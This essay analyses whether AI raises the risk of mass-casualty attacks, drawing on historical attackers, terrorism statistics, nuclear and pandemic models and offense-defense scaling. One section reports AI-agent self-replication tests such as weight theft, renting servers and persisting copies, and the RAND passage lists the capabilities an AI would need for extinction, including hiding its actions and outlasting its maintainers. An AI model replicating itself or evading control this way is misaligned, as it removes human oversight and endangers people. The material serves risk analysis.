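A disturbed loner can shoot people at a school but probably can't release a plague. Amodei says virologists tend to be stable people with a lot to lose, which fits a more general claim that the ability and the motive to kill many people may be negatively correlated. AI would break that correlation by giving the loner a virologist's skill.

An example with invented numbers shows what the correlation adds. Suppose that 30,000 people can make a pandemic pathogen and that each has a one in 10 million chance of trying to release one in a given year. That works out to about one attempt every 330 years. Now suppose AI gives the same skill to three million ordinary people, each ten times as likely to try. There would be three attempts a year, a thousand times as many as before, though the number of holders rose only a hundredfold.

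Only the last factor of ten comes from the correlation. If virologists had been as dangerous as everybody else, attempts would still have gone up a hundredfold. So disproving the correlation would weaken Amodei's argument without refuting it.

Amodei gives examples of the correlation but no data. The best data come from a database of plots and attacks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear materials, kept by the research consortium START at the University of Maryland. Binder (2025), in *Foundational Datasets*, finds that the people behind them generally lack significant chemical or biological skill. We would expect this with or without the correlation, because skilled people are so rare. The 30,000 skilled people are about one in 270,000 of the world's population, so if a random person had carried out each of the 284 attacks in the database, probably none of the attackers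 would have been among them.

Many terrorists are relatively well educated, which seems to point the other way. Amodei attributes this to a selection effect. If only able people can complete a difficult attack, the successful attackers will all be able, however rare the motive is among able people. He predicts that once attacks no longer require much ability, a substantial number of less able people will start to carry them out, as they already do with crimes that need little skill, such as school shootings.

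### Whether willing people would go through with it

Amodei says the best objection to his view is one he has rarely seen raised. Even if an AI system could help with a biological attack, people who want to kill might not use it that way. The attack could infect the attacker, would not appeal to somebody with military fantasies, and is hard to aim at particular victims. It also takes months, and most disturbed people may not have the patience even with an AI system guiding them. Amodei adds in a note that murderers follow fashions. Serial killing was common in the 1970s and 1980s, then declined as mass shootings became more common, and no change in technology explains the shift.

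He thinks this is "very flimsy protection". Motives can change for any reason or none, and a motive to attack has to arise only once. Some attackers have already used language models, though not for biology. The objection also leaves out ideological terrorists such as the 9/11 hijackers, who spent a long time preparing. Progress in biology might also make it possible to aim an attack at people of a particular ancestry, which would remove one reason attackers might find such weapons unappealing.

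That last reply is weaker than it sounds, because the motive has to arise in somebody who can carry the act through, and one success has to be enough to cause a catastrophe. A person who gives up after three weeks is not a holder, however good the model, so the patience objection is a reason to expect fewer holders. That objection may also weaken over time. Amodei expects powerful AI to work on its own for weeks, ordering materials and directing experiments. A person with such a system would need much less patience than one who has to follow instructions, but would still risk infecting themselves.

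### Four attackers and why they fell short

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is the clearest case of a group that wanted something like a catastrophe and worked on weapons that might have caused one. Its leader, Asahara Shoko, believed that he would emerge from an apocalypse as a new Christ. After the cult failed to win seats in the Japanese parliament, it set out to start the apocalypse itself. *Existential Terrorism* (Kallenborn and Ackerman, 2023) reports that it even sought a device to cause earthquakes.

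Bleek writes in *CNS Issue Brief* that Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme is the most extensive uncovered outside a government. The cult's scientists grew anthrax bacteria in the early 1990s and released them from an office building and from trucks upwind of the Imperial Palace. The security news site OODA Loop recounts that the wet mixture kept clogging the sprayers and that the strains the cult had ordered were harmless. The lead biologist, Seiichi Endo, had trained in virology at Kyoto University, but he also failed with Ebola. The cult then turned to nerve gas. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led a study of the programme, thinks chemistry suited the cult better. He said in CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) that a trained chemist can follow a recipe, but growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel".

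Aum had the motive, money, and a trained virologist, and Bleek concludes that repeated failure did not deter the cult. But it lacked a dangerous strain and practical laboratory skill. Whether AI can supply that skill is still in dispute.

In autumn 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators, and five people died. The FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, who worked on anthrax at an army laboratory. He killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could charge him, so no court tested the case. If the FBI was right, Ivins had far more relevant skill than anyone in Aum but far less desire to kill, which is apparently why he stopped short of mass killing. Some of the letters told the reader to take penicillin, anthrax does not spread from person to person, and the FBI thought he wanted to revive support for his vaccine work.

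The case allows a rough estimate of how often skilled people attack. If about 30,000 people had the relevant skills over the last 30 years, there was one attack in 900,000 person-years, or roughly one in a million per person per year. With only one case, any rate between one in 160,000 and one in 36 million would be statistically compatible with the data. The estimate may be too low, because fewer people had the skills in the 1990s and because Binder mentions criminal insiders who also sought sophisticated biological agents. But it is a rate for small attacks, and the letters are not an example of a skilled person trying to kill millions.

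Theodore Kaczynski had the ambition but lacked the relevant skill. He wanted a revolution against "the economic and technological basis of the present society" (quoted in Torres, *Agential Risks*, 2016), but Torres thinks he never expected his home-made bombs to achieve it. He kept up his bombing campaign for 17 years, and the FBI caught him only after his brother recognised his writing, so a lack of patience would not have stopped him. He also had a doctorate in mathematics, and Amodei believes that models without safeguards may be close to guiding someone with a science or engineering degree, but no degree in biology, through the whole process of making a biological weapon.

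Al-Qaeda wanted mass casualties but not the end of the world. Torres describes its goal as imposing Islamic law everywhere, which requires survivors. Osama bin Laden called acquiring weapons of mass destruction a religious duty, and the group, like Aum, tried to buy nuclear material on the black market. Al-Qaeda never got any usable material. In *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism*, Bunn (2006) notes that none of the known cases of stolen bomb material seems to have involved a real buyer, perhaps because each side has to worry that the other is a swindler, a killer or a government agent. By then the hunt for al-Qaeda after 2001 had also badly damaged its central organisation.

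AI advice could have helped Aum and Kaczynski more than Ivins, who did not need it, or al-Qaeda, whose nuclear plans failed because it lacked plutonium or enriched uranium.

### How common the wish is

Kallenborn and Ackerman argue, much as Bostrom does, that among 8 billion people at least a handful will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, out of despair, delusion or a private system of belief. That could mean as few as one person in a billion, far below Bostrom's guess of more than one in a million for the apocalyptic residual. The two figures are compatible because "a handful" is a minimum, but the conclusion depends on which is closer to the true rate. Three million holders chosen at random would include about three such people at one in a million, but at one in a billion there would be only a 0.3 percent chance of including any.

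Kallenborn and Ackerman are more reassuring about groups. At present, one person working alone would find it much harder to do existential harm than a group would, and a group needs a shared ideology. They think few ideologies could motivate a group to destroy the world. Some movements, as Aum did, believe a corrupt world has to end so that a better one can replace it. Some extreme environmentalists consider humanity a disease of the planet. Strong negative utilitarianism, the philosophical view that reducing suffering matters most, could make ending all human life look like an act of kindness, but Kallenborn and Ackerman know of no violent group that has adopted it. They think terrorists are extremely unlikely to cause existential harm in the near to medium term.

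They are less reassuring if AI can do the work of several specialists, because a lone attacker would no longer have to recruit anyone. The change could be large, since formal groups were behind 64 percent of the events in the START database and lone individuals behind 14 percent.

Torres sorts the possible destroyers into five kinds (superintelligent machines, people with private grievances, ecoterrorists, religious terrorists and rogue states) and asks whether each would press a "doomsday button" if everybody had one. Torres thinks most states and political terrorists would not, because they want to change the world or rule it, but that Kaczynski and the two Columbine school shooters probably would have. The shooters killed 13 people in 1999, but they had also planted propane bombs that failed to explode in a cafeteria with 488 students.

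These verdicts are guesses about dead or imprisoned people. The button also measures only the wish to destroy, because pressing it takes a second. Making a weapon takes months of work, during which an attacker can lose interest or get caught. Real attackers therefore need persistence too, and Amodei's best objection is that they lack it.

Torres argues that to press a button that killed everyone, a person would have to want to die as well as to kill, and no notable group has wanted both. But a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale leaves up to 85 percent of people alive, so an attacker could cause one and hope to survive. *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (Torres, 2023) has a later typology that is more useful for such cases. It separates attackers by whether they want to kill a large part of humanity, destroy civilization, set off a global war, or cause extinction. Kaczynski wanted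 to destroy civilization, and Aum wanted to set off a global war. The environmental group RISE, which Kallenborn and Ackerman also discuss, planned to kill off humanity and repopulate the Earth with a few enlightened revolutionaries. None of these plans required the attackers to die.

Counting people with such goals is much harder than classifying them. The START database covers 593 events from 1990 to 2024, including plots that never became attacks. Attackers used a biological agent in 28 of the 284 attacks and attempts, and since 2011 all of those agents have been toxins, which cannot spread from person to person. Binder could confirm 546 deaths, or about two per attack. The number of events has fallen since about 2000, and no year since 2017 has had more than ten.

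But most of these events provide little evidence about whether the attackers wanted to kill on a large scale. They include 22 attacks by opponents of abortion and eight by animal-rights activists. At least 43 percent of the attacks took place during an insurgency, where fighters can use chemicals as another battlefield weapon. START also relies on public sources, so it misses any plot that the police kept secret. Still, the figures show that access to poisons has rarely been enough to produce a massacre.

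### What a clean record can prove

Nobody has ever deliberately caused a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale. If the hazard rate is H per year, the chance of seeing t years without a catastrophe is e^(−Ht). With an H of 10 percent, 30 quiet years would have a chance of e^(−3), or about 5 percent, and with any higher H they would be even less likely. Statisticians would therefore say that 30 quiet years rule out a hazard rate above 10 percent at 95 percent confidence. Setting e^(−Ht) equal to 0.05 gives the general limit:

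H ≤ 3/t

This limit is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the record, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero. The chance that H is below 3/t also depends on what somebody believed about H before looking at the record, so it need not be 95 percent.

The limit does not depend on N, the number of holders, because the record counts catastrophes no matter who causes them. It can therefore be calculated without knowing N, but it applies only to the product Np. Getting a limit on p requires dividing by N, and the result is usually weak. If there were 100 holders during the 30 quiet years, p could still be as high as one in 1,000 a year.

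If N then grows a hundredfold and p stays the same, the limit on the hazard rate grows a hundredfold too.

| Years without a catastrophe | Highest hazard rate that fits the record | Same p, 100 times as many holders |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% a year | 30 catastrophes a year |
| 30 | 10% a year | 10 catastrophes a year |
| 100 | 3% a year | 3 catastrophes a year |
| 300 | 1% a year | 1 catastrophe a year |

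The old record can't rule out even ten catastrophes a year, which nobody expects, so it can't rule out any more plausible rate. To keep the hazard rate of 10,000 holders below 1 percent, p has to be below one in a million. Showing that p is that low for a group of 100 holders would take 30,000 years without a catastrophe. After N jumps, it takes another 30 years without a catastrophe to bring the upper limit on the hazard rate back down to 10 percent.

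Years with no holders provide no evidence about p. Bunn thinks there may have been no group both capable of nuclear terrorism and interested in it until the late 1980s, when Aum and al-Qaeda began to take shape. If so, the absence of nuclear terrorism in the four decades before that is not evidence of how such groups behave. The absence of engineered pandemics is equally uninformative if nobody outside a government has yet been able to cause one. The historical record is even less useful for extinction, since, as Kallenborn and Ackerman point out, nobody would be left to study a successful attack.

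Failed attempts are more informative, because people can try without being holders. Bleek counts Aum and the anthrax letters as the only two known non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an aerosolized biological weapon. Two in about 35 years is a rate of roughly 6 percent a year, and the record rules out a rate above 18 percent at the same level of confidence. Such attacks were very difficult during that period, so the rate would be a poor guide if AI made them easy.

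### Multiplying groups, attempts and success rates

Bunn tried to estimate the risk of nuclear terrorism one step at a time. He assumed that two groups wanted a nuclear bomb and had some chance of getting one, and that each had a 30 percent chance per year of seriously trying to get a bomb or the material for one. He then divided the attempts among four routes.

| Route | Share of attempts | Chance of success |
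|---|---|---|
| Theft by outsiders | 20% | 20% |
| Theft with an insider's help | 30% | 30% |
| Black market | 30% | 20% |
| Supply by a state | 20% | 5% |

Multiplying across each row and adding the results gives a 20 percent chance that an attempt obtains the material. Bunn put the chance of turning the material into a working bomb at 40 percent and the chance of delivering and detonating it at 70 percent, so an attempt has a 5.6 percent chance of ending in an explosion. With 0.6 attempts a year, the chance of a nuclear attack is 3.4 percent a year and 29 percent over a decade. The ten-year figure happened to match the average answer in a poll of security experts that Senator Richard Lugar ran in 2005.

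Bunn's groups are not holders, since most of their attempts fail. One bomb would also not be a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale. Bunn put the cost of an attack at $4 trillion, less than a tenth of world GDP at the time.

He acknowledged that the inputs were uncertain. He knew of only three to six attempts in the previous 15 years, or a 10 to 20 percent chance of an attempt per year for each of two groups. He used 30 percent to allow for undetected attempts. Without that allowance, his model gives a ten-year risk of 11 to 21 percent. Halving both the chance of getting the material and the chance of making it work reduces his result from 29 percent to 8 percent.

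One critic, Arms Control Wonk (2007), found the calculation plausible but would have put the probability ten times lower, because fissile material is so hard to obtain. The chance of no attack in the 20 years since Bunn published his model was about 50 percent by his estimate and about 93 percent by the critic's. The absence of an attack therefore favours the critic's estimate by less than two to one, which is weak evidence for settling a tenfold disagreement.

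The model is more useful for comparing policies, although one of Bunn's comparisons contains an error. He considers a counterterrorism campaign that eliminates a fifth of the groups and makes the rest 40 percent less likely to succeed, and calculates that the ten-year risk falls from 29 to 9.4 percent. But he applies the 40 percent cut to the yearly risk of 3.4 percent instead of the 5.6 percent chance per attempt. The correct figure is about 15 percent, which is still a large reduction for a campaign that leaves most of the groups intact.

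Some earlier models gave every facility with bomb material a fixed chance of theft, so the risk rose in proportion to the number of facilities. Bunn starts instead from the number of groups that might attempt a theft, because a few groups can make only a few attempts however many targets there are. The argument about AI also depends on whether the risk is calculated from the number of targets or the number of groups. If a thousand more laboratories gained a dangerous capability but no more people wanted to misuse it, those who did would have more places to steal from, but the risk would not rise a thousandfold.

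In Bunn's model, if AI doubled the chance of turning stolen material into a working bomb from 40 to 80 percent, the ten-year risk would rise from 29 to 51 percent. If that chance stayed at 40 percent but AI brought ten times as many groups within reach of a bomb, the risk would be 97 percent. Both changes would probably happen together, because Bunn expects groups to try more often when they think they will succeed.

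## How much damage one actor can do, and harms that spread by themselves

Bunn tried to estimate the probability of a terrorist nuclear explosion, which might kill hundreds of thousands of people. It would take more than a thousand such explosions to reach the threshold of 1.2 billion deaths. A bomb has a *damage ceiling*, a limit on the harm that one act by one actor can do. If the ceiling is below the threshold for a catastrophe, no single attack can cause one, so we should calculate the chance of at least k successful attacks, where k is the threshold divided by the ceiling, rather than the chance of at least one.

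### Catastrophes that take many attacks

If attacks are independent and the expected number over some period is m, the number of attacks follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly n attacks is e^(−m) × m^n / n!. The chance of at least k attacks is one minus the total chance of 0 through k − 1 attacks.

Suppose that each attack destroys a city and that civilization can survive the loss of 99 cities but not 100. If the expected number of attacks is 50, at least one is practically certain, but the chance of 100 or more is only about one in 3 billion. That chance rises to about 2 percent if 80 attacks are expected, 51 percent if 100 are, and 97 percent if 120 are. The chance of catastrophe also rises steeply in the "easy nukes" case, where it would take 1,200 bombs that each kill a million people. If 1,000 explosions are expected, the chance is about one in 2 billion, and if 1,400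 are expected, catastrophe is all but certain.

Anyone who predicts a catastrophe from limited attacks therefore has to show that the expected number of successful attacks is close to k or higher. This requirement is weaker when the expected number is uncertain. Someone who thinks there is a 5 percent chance that it is 200 and a 95 percent chance that it is 50 should put the chance of 100 or more successful attacks at about 5 percent.

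The attacks also have to come close together. If one city of a million people were destroyed every month, destroying 1,200 cities would take a century. The attacks would kill 12 million people a year, while the world's population currently grows by about 70 million a year.

Imitation makes large numbers of attacks much more likely because it causes attacks to cluster. The next table gives the chance of 100 or more attacks when each attack inspires r others on average, for r = 0, 0.30 (the estimate for American mass killings) and 0.75 (the estimate for hijackings for transport).

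| Attacks inspired by each attack (r) | 50 attacks expected, including imitations | 50 attacks expected, plus imitations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 3 billion | 1 in 3 billion |
| 0.30 | 1 in 38,000 | 1.5% |
| 0.75 | 6% | 99% |

In the middle column, every row has the same average number of attacks, and only the clustering changes. In the last column, imitation also raises the average, to 71 attacks when r is 0.30 and to 200 when it is 0.75. The table leaves out the opposite reaction, in which early attacks lead governments to clamp down.

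### Why one release can be enough

A contagious pathogen does not have a damage ceiling of this kind, because the people it infects spread it to others. Epidemiologists use R for the average number of further cases that each case causes. One case leads to R cases, then R², then R³. If R is below one, these numbers shrink, and the expected total is 1/(1 − R), the same formula as for imitated attacks, which gives 2 cases if R is 0.5 and 10 if R is 0.9. If R is above one, the numbers grow until the pathogen begins to run out of people to infect.

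A simple model shows how far it can get. Suppose a share z of a large population is eventually infected, and each infected person passes the disease to R people chosen at random. The average number of infections that reach any given person is then Rz, and the chance that none do is e^(−Rz). The people whom no infection reaches are the share 1 − z, so:

z = 1 − e^(−Rz)

An outbreak can die out by luck while it is still small, and the same equation gives the chance that a single case starts a large one.

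| R | Chance that one case starts a large outbreak | Share of the population infected if it does | Death rate among the infected that would kill 15% of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 18% | 18% | 85% |
| 1.5 | 58% | 58% | 26% |
| 2 | 80% | 80% | 19% |
| 3 | 94% | 94% | 16% |

The table is closer to a worst case than to a forecast, because the model assumes that nobody is immune and nobody changes their behaviour. People lower R by staying at home when a disease is killing those around them, and they do so more readily when the disease is deadlier. Vaccines and early detection also lower R.

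The attacker's resources hardly matter in this model. If cases double with each round of infection, it takes 30 rounds to get from one case to a billion, and 20 rounds if the attacker starts with a thousand cases. A lone attacker and a rich terrorist group could therefore cause epidemics of about the same size, whereas with bombs the group would do far more damage. Because Bostrom's definition of a Type-1 vulnerability trades off ease against destructiveness, a pathogen like this could be quite hard to make and still be one.

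### Pandemics and computer worms so far

No pandemic in the last century has come close to 15 percent. The World Health Organization estimated that Covid-19 caused 14.9 million more deaths than normal in 2020 and 2021, about 0.2 percent of the world's population, and world GDP fell by about 3 percent in 2020. The 1918 influenza pandemic killed perhaps 50 million people, nearly 3 percent of the world's population. Covid-19 spread widely but killed well under 1 percent of the people it infected. A disease can be both contagious and deadly, though. Smallpox killed about three in ten of the people who caught it, before vaccination eradicated it.

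These were all natural diseases. An engineered one could be worse, but no evidence shows how much worse a small group could make it.

Computer worms also spread by themselves. In May 2017 the WannaCry worm infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries within days. It encrypted their files and demanded a ransom, and British hospitals had to cancel thousands of appointments. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. A security researcher limited the damage by registering a web address he found in the worm's code, which turned out to work as an off switch.

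NotPetya followed in June 2017. The American and British governments blamed it on the Russian military. The attackers hid it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program, and it spread to companies around the world, including the shipping firm Maersk, the drug maker Merck and even the Russian oil company Rosneft. The White House put the damage at about $10 billion.

NotPetya is the most expensive cyberattack on record, but it fell far short of Bostrom's standard. Halving world GDP for a decade would have cost about $400 trillion at 2017 prices, or 40,000 times as much. A worm can infect only computers that have the flaws it exploits, and owners can patch those flaws and restore their files from backups, which limits the damage. The limit is higher if most of the world's computers run the same software, or if the worm can find new flaws as it spreads.

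NotPetya also shows that self-propagating harm can go far beyond what the attacker wanted. If its target was Ukraine, as most analysts think, nearly all of the damage elsewhere was a side effect. Someone who wants only a small disaster might therefore start a catastrophe with something that spreads, and many more people want a small disaster than belong to the apocalyptic residual. Someone who wants no disaster at all might also start one. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, apparently without intending damage, and a design mistake caused it to disable several thousand machines, perhaps a tenth of the internet at the time.

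### AI agents that copy themselves

An AI agent could in principle spread like a worm. R would then be the average number of new machines on which each copy started another copy before somebody shut it down. The agent would have a big advantage over WannaCry because it could look for a different way into each network.

In April 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute published RepliBench, a set of 86 tasks in 20 groups. They test the abilities an agent would need to copy itself across the internet: getting money and computing power, stealing a model's weights, setting up a copy on a new machine, and keeping the copy running. The best of the five models tested, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten tries in 15 of the 20 groups, and in nine of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. The models could rent servers, write programs that spread themselves,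 and steal weights from systems with simple protections. They had trouble with identity checks and with setting up copies that would last.

The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on its self-replication tests rose from about 5 percent in 2023 to about 60 percent in 2025, but concluded that an attempt would be unlikely to succeed in the real world. The tests mostly measure each ability separately in a controlled setting, while a real agent would have to get through every stage in turn. For example, an agent with a 60 percent chance at each of four stages would complete all four only 13 percent of the time. But if the agent could try again, and failures were independent and had no consequences, eight attempts by each copy would bring R to about one. The tests also measure what models can do when told to, not whether they would do it unprompted.

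The hardware a model needs limits how easily an AI-driven worm could spread. A model as large as Kimi K3 can run only on expensive servers, and their owners would probably notice a stranger using them. The worm could instead carry a small program that sends requests to a model on a company's servers, but the company could then cut it off. Smaller models that run on ordinary graphics cards avoid both problems but are less capable.

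Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* judged existing systems incapable of causing a loss of human control. They would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they do, getting access to real-world systems and resisting attempts to shut them down. But that assessment and the self-replication results are older than some of the models now in use. The institute later found that GPT-6 Astra could take over a hardened network, which draws on one of the skills an agent would need to spread.

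### How large the largest attack is likely to be

A fixed ceiling on damage is a simplification even for guns and bombs, because attacks of the same kind vary widely in how many people they kill. *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events* (Clauset, Young and Gleditsch, 2007) analysed terrorist attacks worldwide since 1968. The 9,101 fatal attacks killed about four people on average, but the attack on New York on 11 September 2001 killed 2,749. The paper found that this attack fits the same statistical pattern as the small ones, although most people regard it as an outlier.

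Deaths per attack follow a power law, in which the frequency of attacks that kill x people is proportional to x^(−α). The estimated value of α is about 2.4. The chance that an attack kills *at least* x people therefore falls in proportion to x^(−1.4), so attacks ten times as deadly are about 25 times as rare. Human heights, by contrast, follow a bell curve, and nobody is ten times as tall as the average. If Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building.

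Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, tested whether the 2001 attack was a fluke. They removed it from a list of 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007, fitted several curves to the rest, and calculated the chance of at least one attack that large in those 40 years. The chance was between 11 and 35 percent, depending on the curve. The power law gave the highest figures, and a log-normal curve, which has a thinner tail, gave the lowest. The data on large attacks were not enough to show which curve was right, so an estimate for much larger attacks depends heavily on which one the researcher picks.

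The risk also depended strongly on the number of attacks. For 2012 to 2021, they estimated a 4 to 12 percent chance of another attack on that scale with 400 deadly attacks a year, 19 to 46 percent with 2,000, and 64 to 94 percent with 10,000. This matters for the argument about many holders because more attacks also mean a deadlier worst attack. With an α of 2.4, ten times as many attacks make the largest one about five times as deadly.

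Even so, the worst conventional attack would fall far short of Bostrom's threshold. If the power law held up to 1.2 billion deaths, 2,000 deadly attacks a year would produce one that large about every 1.2 billion years. For attacks in which the attacker and target came from different countries, α was lower, at 1.93, and the same calculation gives one about every 1.2 million years. Both figures are unreliable, because a modest change in α changes the result a thousandfold and the largest attack in the data killed fewer than 3,000 people. But they suggest that even a large increase in shootings and bombings would not cause a catastrophe.

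Unconventional weapons are the main reason for doubt. Clauset and Woodard note that chemical and biological attacks have a heavier-tailed size distribution than shootings and bombings, but have been too rare at every size to add much to the total risk. If AI made them common, the past mix of attacks would be a poor guide to future risk. The method also assumes that the processes behind terrorism stay roughly the same, which Clauset and Woodard consider unlikely over the long term.

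Wars between states have a much heavier tail. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) studied the 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. For those with at least 7,061 battle deaths, α was about 1.53, so a war ten times as deadly was only about 3.4 times as rare. If this pattern still holds, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War, which killed 16.6 million in battle, is 43 percent per century. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) finds that longer wars are not necessarily more severe, and that civil wars last far longer than wars between states but tend to kill fewer people.

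The decades without a great war since 1945 do not show that the danger has fallen. In Clauset's simulations, which held the risk constant, 64 years with so few large wars had a 62 percent chance of occurring. He calculated that the pattern would have to continue for about another century before anyone could tell it from luck. The test is weak because there have been so few large wars, and Clauset acknowledges good evidence from other research that some causes of war have diminished. He cannot explain why the pattern of wars has held steady through two centuries of change in population and weapons.

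Extending the pattern further, Clauset calculated a median wait of 1,339 years for a war with a billion battle deaths, with a 5 percent chance of waiting less than 400 years and a 5 percent chance of waiting more than 11,000, according to Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*. The median implies about a 5 percent chance per century, about 600 times the higher of the two rates calculated above for terrorism. States can mobilise whole economies and draw in allies, and each side's attacks provoke the other's. On this evidence, a few powerful holders at war are a greater danger than any number of terrorists with conventional weapons.

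Pandemics also seem to have a very heavy tail. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) cites research in which the tail index of pandemic deaths, which corresponds to α − 1, is below one. In a power law with an index that low, the average never settles, because sooner or later a new event is large enough to raise it substantially. The real average must be finite, since a pandemic can kill at most about 8 billion people. But the average over past pandemics is still a poor guide to the expected harm, because most of that harm comes from events larger than any so far.

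### Mass death, collapse and extinction

Killing 15 percent of humanity would be a catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, but it would leave about 6.8 billion people alive. Civilization could collapse if the survivors failed to keep farms, power stations and governments running. Extinction is far harder to cause because it requires killing everyone, including people who have isolated themselves in remote places.

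A 2025 RAND study, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, examined the last of these outcomes. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team of three hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this. They asked only whether an AI system could succeed in killing everybody, not whether it would try.

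The team thought nuclear war was the least plausible route to extinction, because some people would probably survive the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter even if an AI system launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads. Fires in the most fuel-dense areas would put less ash into the air than the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to irradiate all the world's farmland. Vermeer still calls the result "cataclysmic", so it could easily be a catastrophe on Bostrom's scale.

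The team considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. A pathogen that killed 99.99 percent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough to revive the species. The team thought a combination of pathogens could probably be designed to kill nearly everyone it reached, but someone would still have to hunt down the isolated communities that remained. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, the report concludes that the team could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk and could not rule it out.

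The third scenario was deliberate heating of the planet. The team found that ordinary climate change would not cause extinction, because people could move towards the poles. But much more powerful greenhouse gases exist, and making enough of them in secret could leave nowhere habitable. According to The Sociable, the report calls this "a true extinction threat" but says it is unclear what AI would contribute. Making enough of these gases would take industrial production on a vast scale, which puts it out of reach of individuals and small groups.

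Vermeer's team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction:

- the goal of doing so;
- control over the physical systems involved, such as weapons or chemical plants;
- the ability to persuade people to help and to hide what it was doing;
- the ability to keep running after the people who maintained it were dead.

The team also concluded that none of the three scenarios could happen by accident. So careless laboratories and small terrorist groups could add to the risk of mass death while adding very little to the risk of extinction, at least by these routes. The report allows for indirect ways that extinction could still happen. An attacker might combine methods, for instance by using nuclear weapons on the places a pathogen had missed, or a much smaller surviving population might later die out in a natural disaster that humanity would survive today.

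*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* calls the report's main conclusion "vastly overconfident". It argues that the report leaves out much of why leading AI researchers worry, and that an AI system could break into banks or cryptocurrency exchanges and hire people to do whatever it needed. It concedes that such scenarios are speculative and that calculation can do little to settle them. The objection is strong against using the study to dismiss the danger from AI systems far more capable than people, since such a system might find threats beyond the three known ones that RAND examined. It is weaker when the actors are people with AI assistants, who would mostly use the kinds of weapon RAND examined.

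Mirror life may be an exception to the idea that isolated people would survive. The molecules of life have a handedness, as gloves do. Proteins in every known organism use left-handed amino acids, and DNA uses right-handed sugars. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal Science against building bacteria in which both are reversed. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules and might not detect mirror bacteria, and the viruses and microbes that limit ordinary bacteria might be unable to attack them. Mirror bacteria could infect people, animals and plants, and could persist in soil and water, so avoiding other people would not protect anyone. It is uncertain how well they would grow outside a laboratory, because some of the nutrients around them would have the wrong handedness. The scientists recommended that nobody create them unless compelling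 evidence emerges that they would be safe. Nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and the scientists thought that developing the ability would take at least a decade and would probably begin in a few well-funded laboratories.

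## Whether defense keeps pace with attack

How far a pathogen or computer worm spreads depends on how well people can block, detect and contain it. Better defenses lower p, the yearly chance that one holder causes a catastrophe, but if N, the number of holders, rises a hundredfold, p has to fall to a hundredth of its value to keep the hazard rate constant. AI helps defenders as well as attackers, and much of the debate is about which side gains more.

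### What the balance measures

The offense-defense balance is, loosely, how easy attacking is compared with defending. Scholars of war often express it as a ratio of costs. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3 to 1 in the defender's favour.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that using such a ratio means assuming that $6 million would be just enough to defeat a defender who had spent $2 million. That need not be true. A wall along an entire border is much more than twice as useful as a wall along half of it, because attackers will go through the gap. France had not extended its fortifications, the Maginot Line, along the Belgian border, and in 1940 the German army took advantage of this. France seems to have left the gap partly because of the cost, so it might have done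 better if both countries had spent twice as much.

Garfinkel and Dafoe model the attacker's expected success as a function of both sides' effort, and ask what happens when both increase their effort in step. In their models of ground invasions and software flaws, such increases help the attacker when both sides' effort is low and the defender once it is high. They call this pattern "offensive-then-defensive scaling".

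Their invasion model has a border with ten points where an attack could come. Only a limited number of troops can usefully fight at one point, and I will call that number one unit. To break through at a point, the attacker needs more than twice the defender's numbers there. The defender has to spread troops across all ten points, while the attacker can concentrate. If each side has one unit, 0.8 units of attackers break through. With two units each it is 1.2, and with four it is back to 0.8. With five, no attackers get through, because the defender has half a unit at every point and the attacker can't bring more than one unit to any of them.

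### A hundred software flaws

The same thing happens with hacking. Suppose a program has 100 flaws. The attacker and the defender each find a share x of them, and what one side finds has no effect on what the other finds. The attacker finds 100x flaws, and the defender has missed a share 1 − x of those, so the number open to attack is:

100 × x × (1 − x)

If a system has 100 flaws and the attacker and defender each find 10 percent of them independently, the attacker will on average know of 9 that the defender has missed. That number rises to 25 if each side finds half, and falls back to 9 if each finds 90 percent. At first the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so better tools mostly give the attacker more to use. Later there is little left to exploit because the defender has found nearly all the flaws.

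Nobody knows x for real software. Bengio and colleagues report that in the final of a competition run by DARPA, the American defense research agency, one AI system found 77 percent of the flaws the organisers had planted. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those experts have overlooked for years.

The model also leaves out new flaws, although new code introduces them all the time. It treats the two sides' searches as independent, but if both use similar AI tools, they will tend to find the same flaws, which favours the defender. If both find exactly the same 50, none of those flaws is left open to attack.

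With many holders, many attackers search separately. A flaw is then open if the defender has missed it and at least one of m attackers has found it:

100 × (1 − x) × (1 − (1 − x)^m)

The defender also has to get each fix installed, because releasing a fix doesn't protect computers that don't have it yet. The last row of the table assumes that a computer's owner installs 80 percent of the fixes in time.

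| Attackers and fixes | x = 0.1 | x = 0.5 | x = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 attacker, every fix installed | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| 10 attackers, every fix installed | 59 | 50 | 10 |
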